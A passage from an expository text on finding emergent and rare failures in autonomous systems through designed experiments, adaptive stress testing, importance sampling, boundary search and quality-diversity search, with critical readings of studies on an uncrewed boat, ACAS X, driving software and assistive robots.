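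The picture is better if the behaviour occurs over a wide range of values. Suppose the backlog forms at one of the five levels for traffic lights, the top two for cars and the bottom two for assistants. It then occupies

1/5 × 2/5 × 2/5 = 3.2%

of the space. Fifty random runs have an 80% chance of producing it, and 142 have a 99% chance. Most of the difficulty lies with behaviour that occupies a much smaller region.

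With thousands of runs, arrays lose much of their advantage over random sampling. A team that does 5,000 random runs will almost certainly cover every pair and three-way combination, and will miss only about 1,000 of the three million four-way combinations. An array can guarantee four-way coverage too, but it needs thousands of runs. NIST's *Table for CA(4,k,6)* lists one with 6,015 runs that covers every four-way combination of 20 factors at six levels. The same number of random runs would miss about 1% of those combinations. Arrays therefore help most when runs are scarce, as they are with a slow, detailed simulator or a real vehicle.

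### Data farming

Military analysts use the term *data farming* for running large designed experiments on simulations. The SEED Center for Data Farming at the US Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey has studied peacekeeping, homeland security and several aspects of warfare.

Susan Sanchez, who works at the school, explains the name by contrast with data mining. Data miners look for patterns in existing records, whereas data farmers manipulate a model so that it "grows" the data they need (Sanchez, 2018). This makes causes easier to identify. If rain and heavy traffic usually occur together in ordinary driving records, an analyst cannot easily tell which one slowed the cars. A designed experiment varies the two independently, so the analyst can separate their effects.

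Data farming is useful for finding emergent behaviour mainly because it involves so many runs. *Data Farming and Defense Applications* describes examining the full range of possible outcomes, with enough experiments to capture and study outliers. A smaller study that reported only average performance could miss them. McDonald, Upton and Horne (2008), in *The Use of Agent-Based Modeling and Data Farming*, applied the method to planning tests of several military systems working together. In their agent-based simulations, each unit follows its own rules, and the overall result comes from the interactions between units.

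The Department of Defense guidebook recommends designed experiments for autonomous systems and says that Pentagon regulations require this kind of statistical planning. It also suggests fitting a *surrogate model*, a simpler formula that predicts the simulator's output, to explore the space quickly. Testers then need to check the large set of simulated results against a few realistic tests.

A surrogate formula that fits 5,000 runs well may smooth over the three in which the system responded unexpectedly. The runs it predicts worst are therefore worth examining before anyone dismisses them as noise.

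### The search-boat experiment

Haugen and colleagues used designed experiments to look specifically for harmful emergent behaviour. They tested a simulated uncrewed boat made by the Norwegian company Kongsberg. The boat receives a distress call giving a vessel's reported position, and the mission succeeds if the boat detects the vessel.

Twelve factors seemed likely to matter, including the wind, the waves, the visibility, and the vessel's heading, speed and distance from its reported position. Others were settings or equipment, such as the resolution of the boat's camera. Testing every combination of two values per factor would have taken 2¹² = 4,096 runs, but the researchers began with an array of 16 runs.

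Six of the factors appeared to affect detection. Haugen and colleagues fitted a regression, a formula that adds up the effects of the factors, and trusted it because it explained 93% of the variation in the results. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a regression with 12 factors and 16 runs explains 80% of the variation on average even if the results are random.

After discussing the results with the company's experts, they continued with the wind, the waves, the visibility and the vessel's heading, speed and distance. They gave each of these six factors five levels and used a 25-run array, which can hold at most six five-level factors. They ran the array once for each of two camera resolutions. The boat missed the vessel in 1 of 25 runs with the low-resolution camera and in 7 of 25 with the high-resolution one.

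The experts then picked combinations whose outcome they could not predict, and the researchers explored the space around each with arrays of eight runs. One such region covered distances of 2.75 to 3.55 km from the reported position, in light waves and moderate wind, with the high-resolution camera. The boat missed the vessel in six of the eight runs.

These eight runs illustrate how a small array can leave the cause of failure unclear. The boat failed in all four runs at 3.55 km. At 2.75 km it succeeded in the two runs with the weaker wind and no waves, and failed in the two with the stronger wind and 3-metre waves. These results suggest that distance matters, but they would also have occurred if distance had no effect and the boat succeeded only when both wind and waves were low. A run at 3.55 km with the weaker wind and no waves could have distinguished between these explanations, but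 the array did not include one.

To check the array, Haugen and colleagues also ran the full grid for this region, 2⁶ = 64 runs, and found 40 failures. They compare the detection rates, 75% for the array and 62.5% for the grid. Eight random runs from the same grid would have found five failures on average, one fewer than the array, so the difference does not mean that arrays are better at finding failures. When most runs in a region fail, almost any way of choosing them will find failures.

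The grid also showed that interactions among several factors affected the result. Haugen and colleagues had chosen their arrays assuming that such higher-order interactions were unlikely to matter. That assumption is risky in a search for emergent behaviour, which arises from interactions.

The whole study took 259 tests, whereas testing every combination in each array would have taken 52,315. The totals match one array of 16 runs, three of 25 and 21 of eight. The researchers say that starting from ideal conditions and changing one factor at a time would have found none of the failures. They recommend their method when resources are limited and the system is not safety-critical.

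With the low-resolution camera, the boat missed the vessel only once in the first array of eight runs around a point the experts had chosen. Strangely, the conditions in that run were among the easiest of the eight by most measures, with the weaker wind, lower waves, shorter distance and better visibility. The researchers repeated the run and got the same result.

Haugen and colleagues then tried to find out how large the failing region was. They centred a new array on the failing point, moved each factor up or down by 10% of its full range, and kept halving the distance. The boat succeeded in every run at 0.16% and failed in every run at 0.08%. They divided these distances by the original 10% and concluded that the probability of failure within the area they investigated is between 0.8% and 1.6%.

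That would be correct if only one factor varied. A strip that covers 1% of a line also covers 1% of its length. But six factors varied, and if the failing region is a small box inside a larger one, its share of the volume is the product of six such ratios:

0.008⁶ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹³ to 0.016⁶ ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

Even at the upper figure, testing random points in the larger box would take about 60 billion runs on average to hit the failure once.

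Eight runs are unlikely to have found such a small region by luck. The region may be narrow in one direction and long in the others, like a sheet of paper. A thin sheet across the whole box would fill about 1% of it, close to what Haugen and colleagues estimate, and their runs would also have missed it because they changed all six factors at once. The failure may instead depend on particular values. In the failing run, the vessel's heading was exactly 90 degrees and the visibility was exactly 18 km, both at the top of their ranges, although another run with the same two values succeeded.

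Haugen and colleagues recommend leaving the boat unchanged when it uses this camera. That seems premature while the cause is unknown, since the miss could come from a fault in the boat's software or in the simulator. Twelve more runs would help determine the shape of the region. Starting from the failing point, testers could raise each of the six factors slightly in one run and lower it slightly in another, keeping the other five fixed. If the boat still misses the vessel in one of these runs, the region probably extends in that direction.

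## Searching for failures defined in advance

When testers can state exactly what counts as a failure, such as a collision, they can use the results of earlier runs to choose later runs that are more likely to produce one. This helps most when failures are rare, because almost all randomly chosen runs would end without a failure.

### The cost of random runs

Suppose a system fails with probability *p*, and a tester estimates *p* from *n* random runs. The standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of *p*, is

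√((1 − *p*) / (*n* × *p*)).

If the system fails once in 10,000 runs and the tester wants a relative error of 10%, this gives

*n* = 0.9999 / (0.0001 × 0.1²) ≈ 1,000,000 runs.

If a system fails once in 10,000 runs, a million runs will include about 100 failures and, at 30 seconds each, take almost a year of computing time. Finding a single failure takes fewer runs, since 30,000 have a 95% chance of including at least one. But a well-developed system may fail far less often than once in 10,000 runs, and finding a failure would then take many more.

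*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in tests of a commercial driverless truck's planning software. In the test scenario, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck while random errors distort the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The truck never collided in 2,000 random runs, which took 26 hours, but its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.15%, at 95% confidence.

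A directed search can aim to find failures, as adaptive stress testing does, or to measure how often they occur, which importance sampling makes possible.

### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most likely way for a system to fail. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) describe using a second program as an opponent of the system under test. At each time step, the opponent chooses a *disturbance*, anything the simulator would otherwise leave to chance, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or a pedestrian's next movement. The simulator then advances one step and the opponent receives a reward. Over many runs, the opponent learns which disturbances produce the highest total reward.

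This makes the simulation a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical form for problems of choosing actions in sequence. The states are those of the simulator, the actions are the disturbances, and any reinforcement-learning method can look for the best sequence. The reward has three parts:

| When | Reward |
|---|---|
| At each step before the end | The logarithm of the disturbance's probability |
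| At the end, if the system has failed | A fixed bonus |
| At the end, if it has not failed | Minus the distance by which it avoided failure |

Adding the logarithms is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so the first part favours failures that need only ordinary disturbances. The last part guides the search before it has found any failure. For example, a simulation in which two aircraft pass 200 metres apart scores better than one in which they pass 2 kilometres apart.

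*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) gives the scoring for a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The opponent loses 10,000 points if a run ends without a collision, plus 1,000 for each metre between the car and the pedestrian. Ending 3 metres apart scores −13,000, ending 1 metre apart scores −11,000, and a collision carries no penalty. Each disturbance subtracts log(1 + *M*), where *M* is roughly the number of standard deviations from normal behaviour. Even 100 disturbances of two standard deviations subtract only 110 points, so the opponent learns to cause a collision first and then to cause it with less unusual behaviour. It caused collisions by exploiting a rule that made the car ignore pedestrians until they were in the road.

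The formula used by Koren and colleagues favours an opponent that delivers a single violent shock over one that makes several small disturbances. It deducts 1.6 points for one disturbance of four standard deviations but 2.8 for four disturbances of one standard deviation, even though the four small ones are about 400 times as likely under the bell curve they use for pedestrians. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by rewarding the log-probability itself.

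Many simulators do not let an outside program read their internal state or set the disturbances directly. Lee and colleagues therefore have the opponent choose only the random seed for each step. The simulator uses the seed to draw a disturbance, then reports the disturbance's probability, whether the system has failed and, if not, how far it is from failing. To return to an earlier situation, the opponent replays the seeds from the start. This method works on software whose internals testers cannot inspect, but it requires a simulator that repeats its runs exactly, and game-engine simulators often do not.

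Their opponent uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which stores the seeds it has tried as branches of a tree. At each branching point, it picks the seed with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* √(log *N* / *m*),

where *Q* is the average total reward that followed the seed, *N* is the number of visits to this point, *m* is the number of times the search picked the seed there, and *c* is a constant. The first term favours seeds that have worked well and the second favours seeds it has rarely tried. Once a run leaves the known part of the tree, random seeds complete it. The search also adds new seeds as visits accumulate. With the settings in the study, a point has about 25 branches after 100 visits.

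### Near-collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that detects possible mid-air collisions and tells pilots to climb, descend or level off. They defined failure as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The simulated pilots obeyed every instruction, responding to the first after five seconds and to any later one after three. The opponent controlled the rest of their flying, and a statistical model built from radar records gave the probability of each manoeuvre.

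The researchers searched from 100 starting situations with two aircraft, using 2,000 runs for each, and found near-collisions in 18 of the situations. In a separate comparison, random simulation with the same computing time found none. Most of the near-collisions had several causes. In one, ACAS X issued a climb command to the higher aircraft, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude before its pilot responded, so it started climbing from below the other aircraft.

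The 18% is not a failure rate, because the starting situations were already likely to lead to a near-collision and the search then picked the best-scoring path from each. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the search may have missed near-collisions in the other 82 situations, so those cannot be counted as safe.

A variant, *differential adaptive stress testing*, searches for scenarios in which one system fails and another does not. Two copies of the simulator, one with each system, run in parallel from the same seeds. The opponent receives the bonus when the first system fails and loses the same amount when the second does. Its reward also increases as the first system gets closer to failure and the second gets further from it. Developers can use this to check whether a new version of a system has faults that the old one lacked.

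Lee and colleagues compared ACAS X with TCAS, the older system it was to replace. They searched from 2,700 starting situations and kept the ten best paths from each, 27,000 in all. In 28 of these paths, ACAS X allowed a near-collision that TCAS avoided. When they reversed the roles, they found 39 paths in which TCAS allowed a near-collision that ACAS X avoided.

They describe the difference as reassuring, but paths from the same starting situation are not independent. The 28 came from 10 starting situations and the 39 from 22. If the two systems were equally prone to such failures, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in twenty. Random simulation gives much better evidence about which system is safer. In one set of 75 million simulated encounters, near-collisions were 17% less likely with ACAS X than with TCAS.

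The differential search is more useful for explaining the exceptions. ACAS X tends to alert later, which avoids unnecessary alerts but gives pilots less time to respond if the aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

### Recovering the true failure rate

*Importance sampling* allows testers to estimate the true failure rate from runs they have deliberately made more dangerous. They choose scenarios from a biased distribution and correct for the bias by weighting each failure. If scenario *x* has natural probability *f*(*x*) and probability *g*(*x*) in the biased runs, the estimate is

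(1/*n*) × the sum of *f*(*x*)/*g*(*x*) over all the runs that failed.

Suppose a pedestrian naturally steps into the road in 1 run in 1,000, and the car hits one in ten of these pedestrians. The true failure rate is 1 in 10,000. The testers now make the pedestrian step out in half of the runs. Out of 1,900 runs, about 950 include a pedestrian in the road and 95 end in a collision. Each collision has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is

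95 × 0.002 / 1,900 = 1 in 10,000.

Its relative error is about 10%, which random sampling would need a million runs to achieve.

The estimate is correct on average as long as the biased runs have some chance of including every scenario that can lead to a failure, but it can still be badly wrong in any one batch. Suppose the car also has a second fault, which appears only when nobody steps out and causes a failure in another 1 run in 10,000. The true rate is then 2 in 10,000. About nine in ten batches of 1,900 runs will contain no failure of this second kind and will give half the true rate. If a batch does contain one, that failure has a weight of about 2, a thousand times the weight of each of the others, and the estimate is almost six times the true rate.

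*Weight degeneracy* is the name for this concentration of the weight in a few runs. *Efficiency versus Robustness under Tail Misspecification* (2026), a finance study, uses two warning signs. One is the largest share of the total weight held by a single run. The other is the *effective sample size*,

1 / (the sum of the squared shares),

which is the number of equally weighted runs that would be as informative. In the batch that contains the second kind of failure, that failure has 91% of the weight of all 96 failures, whose effective sample size is only 1.2.

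In the other nine batches, all the failures have the same weight, so both measures look perfect even though the estimate is too low. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, uses the term *under-coverage* for biased runs that contain too few of some naturally occurring failures.

Weights become less reliable in longer runs because a run's weight is the product of the ratios at all its steps. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), a survey, reports that the effective sample size falls rapidly as runs get longer and involve more variables. If the ratios are independent, with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.1, then 100 steps shrink the effective sample size by a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰ ≈ 14,000, so 10,000 weighted runs give less information than one ordinary run.

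One safeguard is to draw a fraction α of the runs from a distribution aimed at failures and the rest from the natural one. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α). Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use this cap to derive an upper limit on the true failure rate. With confidence 1 − β, the rate is at most

*Z* + √(2*V* ln(2/β) / *n*) + 7*W* ln(2/β) / (3(*n* − 1)),

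where *Z* is the weighted estimate, *V* is the variance of the weighted results and *W* is the cap.

In the pedestrian example the cap is about 2. After 1,900 runs that miss the second fault, the upper limit at 95% confidence is 0.9%, about 90 times the estimate. This limit is high enough to cover the missed failures, but 1,900 random runs without a failure would give a tighter upper limit of 0.16%. Importance sampling can give an estimate that looks precise long before it has enough runs to support a tight upper limit.

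### Accelerated driving tests

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues used importance sampling to test driving software in simulated traffic. The surrounding vehicles follow a model of ordinary driving, but at dangerous moments one of them may make a hostile manoeuvre, with a probability set by a neural network. Because the vehicles otherwise drive normally, most steps leave the run's importance weight unchanged.

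Crashes were so rare that the network had trouble learning from them. Feng and colleagues therefore removed the uneventful steps from its training data, which made up more than 99.7% of all steps in their basic experiment.

That experiment put a simple driving model on a 400-metre stretch of two-lane highway. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million random tests, while tests with biased traffic averaged 91,000, about 2,100 times fewer. The car crashed in 0.32% of the biased tests, roughly 20,000 times as often as in natural traffic, and weighting the crashes corrected the estimate to agree with the natural rate. For 25-kilometre trips, the reduction was smaller, at about 940 times.

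Feng and colleagues also tried training the network on data from its own changing behaviour. Crashes became steadily more common during training, but the resulting estimates of the natural crash rate were too low. A growing number of crashes therefore doesn't prove that a biased test measures the failure rate well.

The researchers then tested a real car, driven by the open-source program Autoware, among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. The estimates reached the same 30% precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. The researchers calculated that natural traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each track.

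The same group has since developed the method into a proposed safety test for independent assessors. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) make simulated drivers occasionally overlook a neighbouring vehicle, and adjust how often this happens until the mix of crashes resembles real records. The resulting traffic has 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. This match is weaker evidence of realism than it seems, because the researchers tuned the simulation using crash data.

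*Part II* (2026) tested a newer version of Autoware on about 3,500 laps of a simulated urban track. The software crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as a human driver. Random simulation could measure a crash rate this high to within 30% in about 10,000 miles, so software this unsafe hardly needs an accelerated test. The result excludes perception errors, because the simulator gave Autoware the exact positions of surrounding objects.

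Researchers have also used adaptive stress testing on systems other than aircraft and simple car models. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies it to ships, and Warner and colleagues applied it to the truck that had survived 2,000 random runs.

### Repeated, unavoidable and unrealistic failures

Warner and colleagues compared adaptive stress testing with *diffusion-based failure sampling*, which trains a generative model to produce dangerous disturbances. After training each method on 1,000 runs, they made 300 more.

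| Method | Runs | Share ending in a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 |

Adaptive stress testing looks far better, but the collisions it found tended to follow a single pattern. Once the opponent has found a high-reward path, the reward does little to steer it towards others, so hundreds of collisions may reveal only one fault.

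The diffusion method is one remedy. It starts with random runs and keeps the 30% in which the vehicles came closest to each other. It trains the generative model on the disturbances from those runs, uses the model to create new ones, and repeats. It therefore learns a range of dangerous disturbances instead of a single best path. Warner and colleagues report that it found more varied failures, caused by more likely errors. But the evidence for variety is thin, because the method produced only nine collisions in the final 300 runs, and their detailed analysis of failure patterns covers only the other method's collisions.

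A simpler remedy is to reward the opponent for causing failures that differ from earlier ones. Testers can also group similar failures after the search, so they do not mistake the number of collisions for the number of faults.

Other failures are ones that no system could have avoided. Lee and colleagues found cases in which two aircraft were about to pass at different altitudes when one suddenly accelerated towards the other, leaving too little time for any instruction to help. In road tests, the usual check is to calculate the braking needed to prevent the collision:

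(closing speed)² / (2 × gap).

Warner and colleagues class a collision as unavoidable if the deceleration needed to avoid it exceeds 7 metres per second squared, the most the truck can achieve. By that measure, four of the nine collisions were unavoidable and five were the planner's fault.

Whether the truck could have avoided a collision depends on when testers calculate the braking it needed. Suppose a vehicle cuts in 20 metres ahead of the truck, travelling 12 metres per second slower. The truck needs to brake at 12²/(2 × 20) = 3.6 metres per second squared, which is well within its ability. If it does nothing for a second, the gap shrinks to 8 metres and the required braking rises to 9 metres per second squared. Testers who did the calculation at that point would judge the collision unavoidable, even though the truck's own delay caused it.

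Testers should therefore calculate how hard the vehicle would have to brake when the hazard appears. Liu and colleagues do this in a separate set of fixed scenarios and exclude those where no driver could brake hard enough. The differential search is another check, because a failure that a second system avoids in much the same situation was probably avoidable.

Unrealistic scenarios are harder to rule out. In some of the near-collisions that Lee and colleagues found, pilots first manoeuvred against the instruction and then obeyed it, or made a very tight turn while the other aircraft descended steeply. The reward for likely disturbances is meant to discourage such cases, but its effect depends on how accurate the probability model is. Lee and colleagues' simulator left out the early traffic warnings that make real pilots more careful, so it overstated the chance of sudden manoeuvres.

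A poor probability model can also make a realistic failure look extremely unlikely. The truck's collisions required errors that shifted the other vehicle's perceived position to the left. If each error is independent and equally likely to go left or right, the probability of 20 leftward errors in a row is about one in a million, but a slightly misaligned sensor would produce them consistently.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, argue that artificial rewards for causing collisions can make traffic less natural. They instead train a neural network on records of human crashes to learn patterns in the vehicles' relative positions, headings and speeds. A second network controls ordinary traffic, and when a risky situation arises, the program adjusts the vehicles' movements towards one of the crash patterns.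 This should produce more believable drivers, but records of human crashes cannot contain dangers that arise only among autonomous vehicles.

A search can also miss failures because of its settings. When Warner and colleagues raised the learning rate of their stress-testing program from 0.0003 to 0.001, the share of training runs that ended in a collision fell from 96% to 3%. Before treating a search that finds nothing as evidence of safety, testers should plant a fault and check that the same search can find it.

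### What such a search can find of emergence

These methods can find emergent behaviour that ends in a failure. Testers have to define the failure in advance but do not need to know what interaction will cause it.

When Lee and colleagues ran their search with three aircraft, it found near-collisions in 25 of 100 starting situations. Some came from the way ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs. In each pair, the two systems exchange messages so that one aircraft goes up and the other goes down. If one aircraft receives conflicting messages from the other two, it normally stays level and the other two fly around it. In rare cases, all three received conflicting messages and got the same instruction, then closed in on one another without gaining any vertical separation. The rule works for two aircraft, and the problem arises only when three interact. The developers already knew about this fault,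 but the search found it without any description of the coordination rule.

The differential search also found an emergent failure in TCAS. Two aircraft approached almost head-on at the same altitude, and TCAS issued its instructions just as they crossed in altitude. By the time the pilots responded, the instructions were bringing the aircraft closer together. TCAS reversed the instructions, but the pilots again responded too late. The aircraft crossed in altitude three times before the near-collision. The simulated pilots obeyed every instruction, but the instructions combined with the delay caused the repeated crossings.

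A search for collisions would probably have steered away from the San Francisco backlog, since stationary cars seldom hit anything. A search for at least 50 cars stopped for two minutes could have found it if the simulation included the remote assistants. Testers can improve their chances of finding unexpected failures by defining them broadly. For example, "no progress for two minutes" covers a queue for remote assistance, four cars giving way to one another and a software crash, without assuming any of these causes.

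Liu and colleagues found one such failure while measuring crashes. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout, Autoware tried to plan a new path around it, hit a software error and stopped permanently. This happened only when the two vehicles were in particular relative positions. Counting only crashes would not have revealed the error, because the car stopped without crashing. The developers fixed it after the researchers reported it.

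Their search is also biased towards situations that would be dangerous for a human-like driver. It estimates the chance that such a driver would crash, and makes the surrounding traffic more hostile only at the moments this estimate marks as dangerous. If the software under test behaves strangely where a human would be in no danger, the search gives that situation no extra testing. Searches for unfamiliar behaviour, or for boundaries where a small change alters the outcome, are better suited to such cases.

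## Searching for behaviour nobody has defined in advance

Testers who cannot say what a failure would look like can still steer a search. They can look for scenarios where a small change produces a large change in behaviour, or reward runs that differ from earlier ones.

### Looking for sudden changes

Suppose a tester moves an obstacle slightly, and an underwater vehicle that had been completing its mission now aborts it and returns home. Either response might be acceptable, but the vehicle's decision-making changed between the two scenarios. Mullins (2018), in *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, calls the point where such a change occurs a *performance boundary* and describes a way to search for these boundaries. The method became part of the Range Adversarial Planning Tool, which US naval test sites use for uncrewed underwater vehicles.

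Testers choose the factors to vary and the results to record, such as the fuel used and the waypoints reached, but they do not have to combine the results into a formula for failure. The program runs a batch of random scenarios and fits a model to the results. It then generates many candidate scenarios, uses the model to score how informative each would be, runs only the highest-scoring ones and repeats the process.

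Mullins tried two models. The first is a *Gaussian process*, which predicts the result at any untried point and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. A candidate's score is

(rate at which the predicted result changes)ᵍ × (uncertainty)ᵛ,

where *g* and *v* set the balance between following known changes and exploring. The second model uses only the completed runs nearest to the candidate:

(variation in the neighbours' results)ᵍ × (mean distance to the neighbours)ᵛ.

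If the results are categories, the variation is the share of neighbour pairs whose results differ. For example, if three of a candidate's five nearest neighbours succeeded and two failed, six of the ten pairs differ, so the variation is 0.6. With both exponents set to 1 and a mean distance of 0.1, the candidate scores 0.06. If the mean distance to the same neighbours were 0.02, it would score 0.012, because earlier runs have already explored that stretch of the boundary.

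If all five neighbours succeeded, the score is zero however far away they are. The search can therefore overlook a small pocket of failure inside a large region of success. Testers can guard against this by spreading some of the runs evenly. Mullins set aside 30,000 of 150,000 runs for this when preparing for a sea trial.

After the search, the program groups the runs by type of outcome, such as "completed the mission but broke a safety rule". It pairs each run with the run of a different type that has the most similar scenario, and keeps the closest pairs. The few differences between the scenarios in a pair give testers a possible reason why the outcomes differed.

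### Results from an underwater vehicle

Mullins first tested the search on an artificial three-variable function with known boundaries. The comparison methods included a Sobol sequence, which is a fixed design similar to a Halton sequence, and LOLA-Voronoi, an existing adaptive method designed to model the output accurately everywhere.

| Method | Share of 3,000 runs near a boundary | Runs before convergence | Computing time |
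|---|---|---|---|
| Sobol sequence | 3.5% | 26,200 | 0.2 s |
| LOLA-Voronoi | 4.2% | – | 246 s |
| Gaussian process | 7.4% | 21,300 | 33 s |
| Nearest neighbours | 12.2% | 12,100 | 2 s |

The nearest-neighbour search placed 3.5 times as many runs near a boundary as the fixed Sobol design. The experiment did not include plain random sampling, but random runs should land near a boundary about as often as Sobol points, since neither method uses earlier results.

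Factors that have no effect on the outcome weaken the search, because they make equivalent scenarios look far apart. When Mullins added up to ten such factors, the share of runs near a boundary fell by about 90% and the search did no better than the fixed design. A revised version of the search estimates how much each factor matters and shrinks the scale of the unimportant ones. This limited the drop to about 15%.

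The revised version then tested a simulated underwater vehicle, with 18 factors that included the start time and the positions of obstacles. The vehicle had to survey three areas, surface in a set place during a time window to transmit data, and return without hitting anything or entering a no-go area. Of the million runs submitted for each method, about 850,000 were valid with the Sobol sequence and 883,000 with the adaptive search. The adaptive search increased the share of samples on the rarer boundaries by at least 50%, but its boundary pairs were only 4% to 8% closer together, a much smaller gain than on the three-variable function. The developers had also deliberately made the vehicle's software poor at decisions to make every type of outcome common, so a reliable vehicle would be harder to test.

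In one pair of scenarios, barriers blocked the vehicle's way, and it eventually left to transmit its data. When the transmission window was shorter, it left earlier and saved enough fuel to complete the mission. On the way home, however, it became trapped between the barriers and the no-go area, and its emergency rules sent it through the no-go area. With the longer window, it failed the mission but stayed safe. This effect of a shorter deadline would be hard to predict from the rules for navigation, fuel and timing taken separately.

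In November 2017 the team ran five boundary pairs on a real vehicle at a naval range in Keyport, Washington State. Three of the boundaries appeared as planned. In the other two pairs, both scenarios initially fell on the same side of the boundary, partly because the real currents differed from the simulated ones. They fell on opposite sides after the team adjusted the time window or the starting battery level.

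A boundary search can also help improve a system. *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) describes finding the conditions in which a neural network that drives a car starts to misbehave, then adding them to its training data. On separate tracks, the retrained network's success rate was up to three times higher on average.

The search can miss a boundary if testers measure the wrong outcome. In another experiment, Mullins ran 40,000 scenarios ten times each, with random errors in the vehicle's estimate of its position. In one scenario, the vehicle sometimes turned back early because it estimated that it had too little fuel to fight the current. The pass-or-fail score varied less there than in other scenarios where nothing interesting happened. The vehicle's closest distance to the survey area varied sharply, so a search that used this distance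 could have found the change.

### Rewarding difference

Like adaptive stress testing, any search that rewards only failure may keep finding the same failure. *DreamTest* (2026), a study of agents trained by reinforcement learning, reports a search that found an average of 36.8 failures per run, 33.0 of which were exact replays. To reward runs for being different instead, the program needs a way to compare what happened in them.

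A *behaviour descriptor* is a short list of numbers that summarises a trace. For a delivery robot, it might contain the share of the run the robot spent standing still and the share it spent reversing. These numbers describe only what the robot did, so two very different scenarios can have the same descriptor.

*Novelty search* scores a run by its mean distance from the most similar runs in an archive:

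novelty = (1/*k*) × the sum of the distances to the *k* nearest stored descriptors.

Suppose the archive contains three runs with the descriptors (0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.1), and *k* is 2. A new run at (0.2, 0.2) is 0.1 from each of its two nearest neighbours, so it scores 0.1. A run at (0.8, 0.1), in which the robot stands still most of the time, is 0.6 and 0.7 from its nearest neighbours, so it scores 0.65. The search changes or combines the settings of high-scoring runs to create the next batch. Once the archive contains the run at (0.8, 0.1), an identical one scores only (0 + 0.6)/2 = 0.3, and a third scores zero, so the search has to keep finding different behaviour.

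*Quality-diversity search* also scores how good or bad each run was. It divides the range of descriptors into cells, which together form a *behaviour map*, and keeps the highest-scoring run in each cell. If each of the robot's two numbers has ten intervals, the map has 100 cells. Suppose testers want to find long delays, and one cell contains a run with a six-minute delay. The search would replace it with a run in the same cell that had a nine-minute delay, but would discard one with a four-minute delay. It would keep a run with a one-minute delay if the cell were empty, because that would be the longest delay found with that kind of behaviour.

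In MAP-Elites, a widely used version, the program starts with random runs. It then repeatedly picks a stored run at random, changes its settings slightly, runs the new scenario and puts the result in the appropriate cell. A harmless run can therefore be a step towards a serious failure in a neighbouring cell. *From Admission to Retention* (Calamita, Mendicini and colleagues, 2026) tested an alternative to random picking in three robotics tasks, favouring stored runs whose variants seemed likely to survive in the archive. A moderate preference made no difference, and a strong one made the results worse.

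### A robot arm and its user

*A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2020) used MAP-Elites to test a robot arm that helps a person pick up a bottle. The person steers with a joystick while the arm's program estimates which bottle they want and moves towards it. The search varied the positions of the bottles and the errors in a simulated user's steering, looking for slow runs, each limited to ten seconds. The map divided the distance between the bottles into 25 intervals and how far the user strayed from the best path into 100, making 2,500 cells.

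With 10,000 runs each, MAP-Elites filled 63.0% of the cells, random sampling filled 48.4%, and an optimiser that searched only for the slowest runs filled 38.9%. Random sampling did worse than MAP-Elites because evenly spread positions rarely put the bottles very close together or very far apart. When the researchers replaced the measure of straying with an estimate of the user's rationality, MAP-Elites filled 62.8% of the cells and random sampling filled only 22.3%.

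In one unexpected failure on the map, the arm stopped at the nearer of two bottles when the user wanted the one directly behind it, even though the user steered almost perfectly. Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced this to two causes. The program gave extra weight to a bottle once the arm was close to it, so its estimated probability that the user wanted the near bottle rose almost to 1. The simulated user also eased off the joystick near each point on the planned path, and so pushed too gently to pull the arm away. When the researchers removed the extra weight, the arm reached the correct bottle. A real user could also have freed the arm by pushing harder.

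They then tested a simpler program that blends the user's commands with the robot's. If the user steered round one side of an obstacle and the robot chose the other, the blended path ran into the obstacle, although either path alone would have been safe. Theorists had already predicted this emergent failure.

A map can make a region look safer than it is. In the experiments by Fontaine and Nikolaidis, MAP-Elites found no failures when the bottles were far apart and the user steered almost perfectly. In *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023) found failures in that region of a similar map, where MAP-Elites had again found none. They trained a neural network to predict the outcome of a scenario, searched its predictions for promising cases, ran those cases in the simulator and retrained the network on the results. Each method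 had 10,000 simulator runs. The new method also combined coverage and severity better than MAP-Elites in two of three test settings, but was not significantly better in the third.

### Group behaviour in robot swarms

The clearest examples of a search finding emergent behaviour come from swarms of very simple robots. In *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors*, Mattson and Brown (2023) describe robots with a single sensor that detects only whether another robot is in front. Each robot uses one pair of wheel speeds when it detects another robot and a second pair when it does not. Four wheel speeds therefore control the whole swarm, and none of them specifies a group or a formation.

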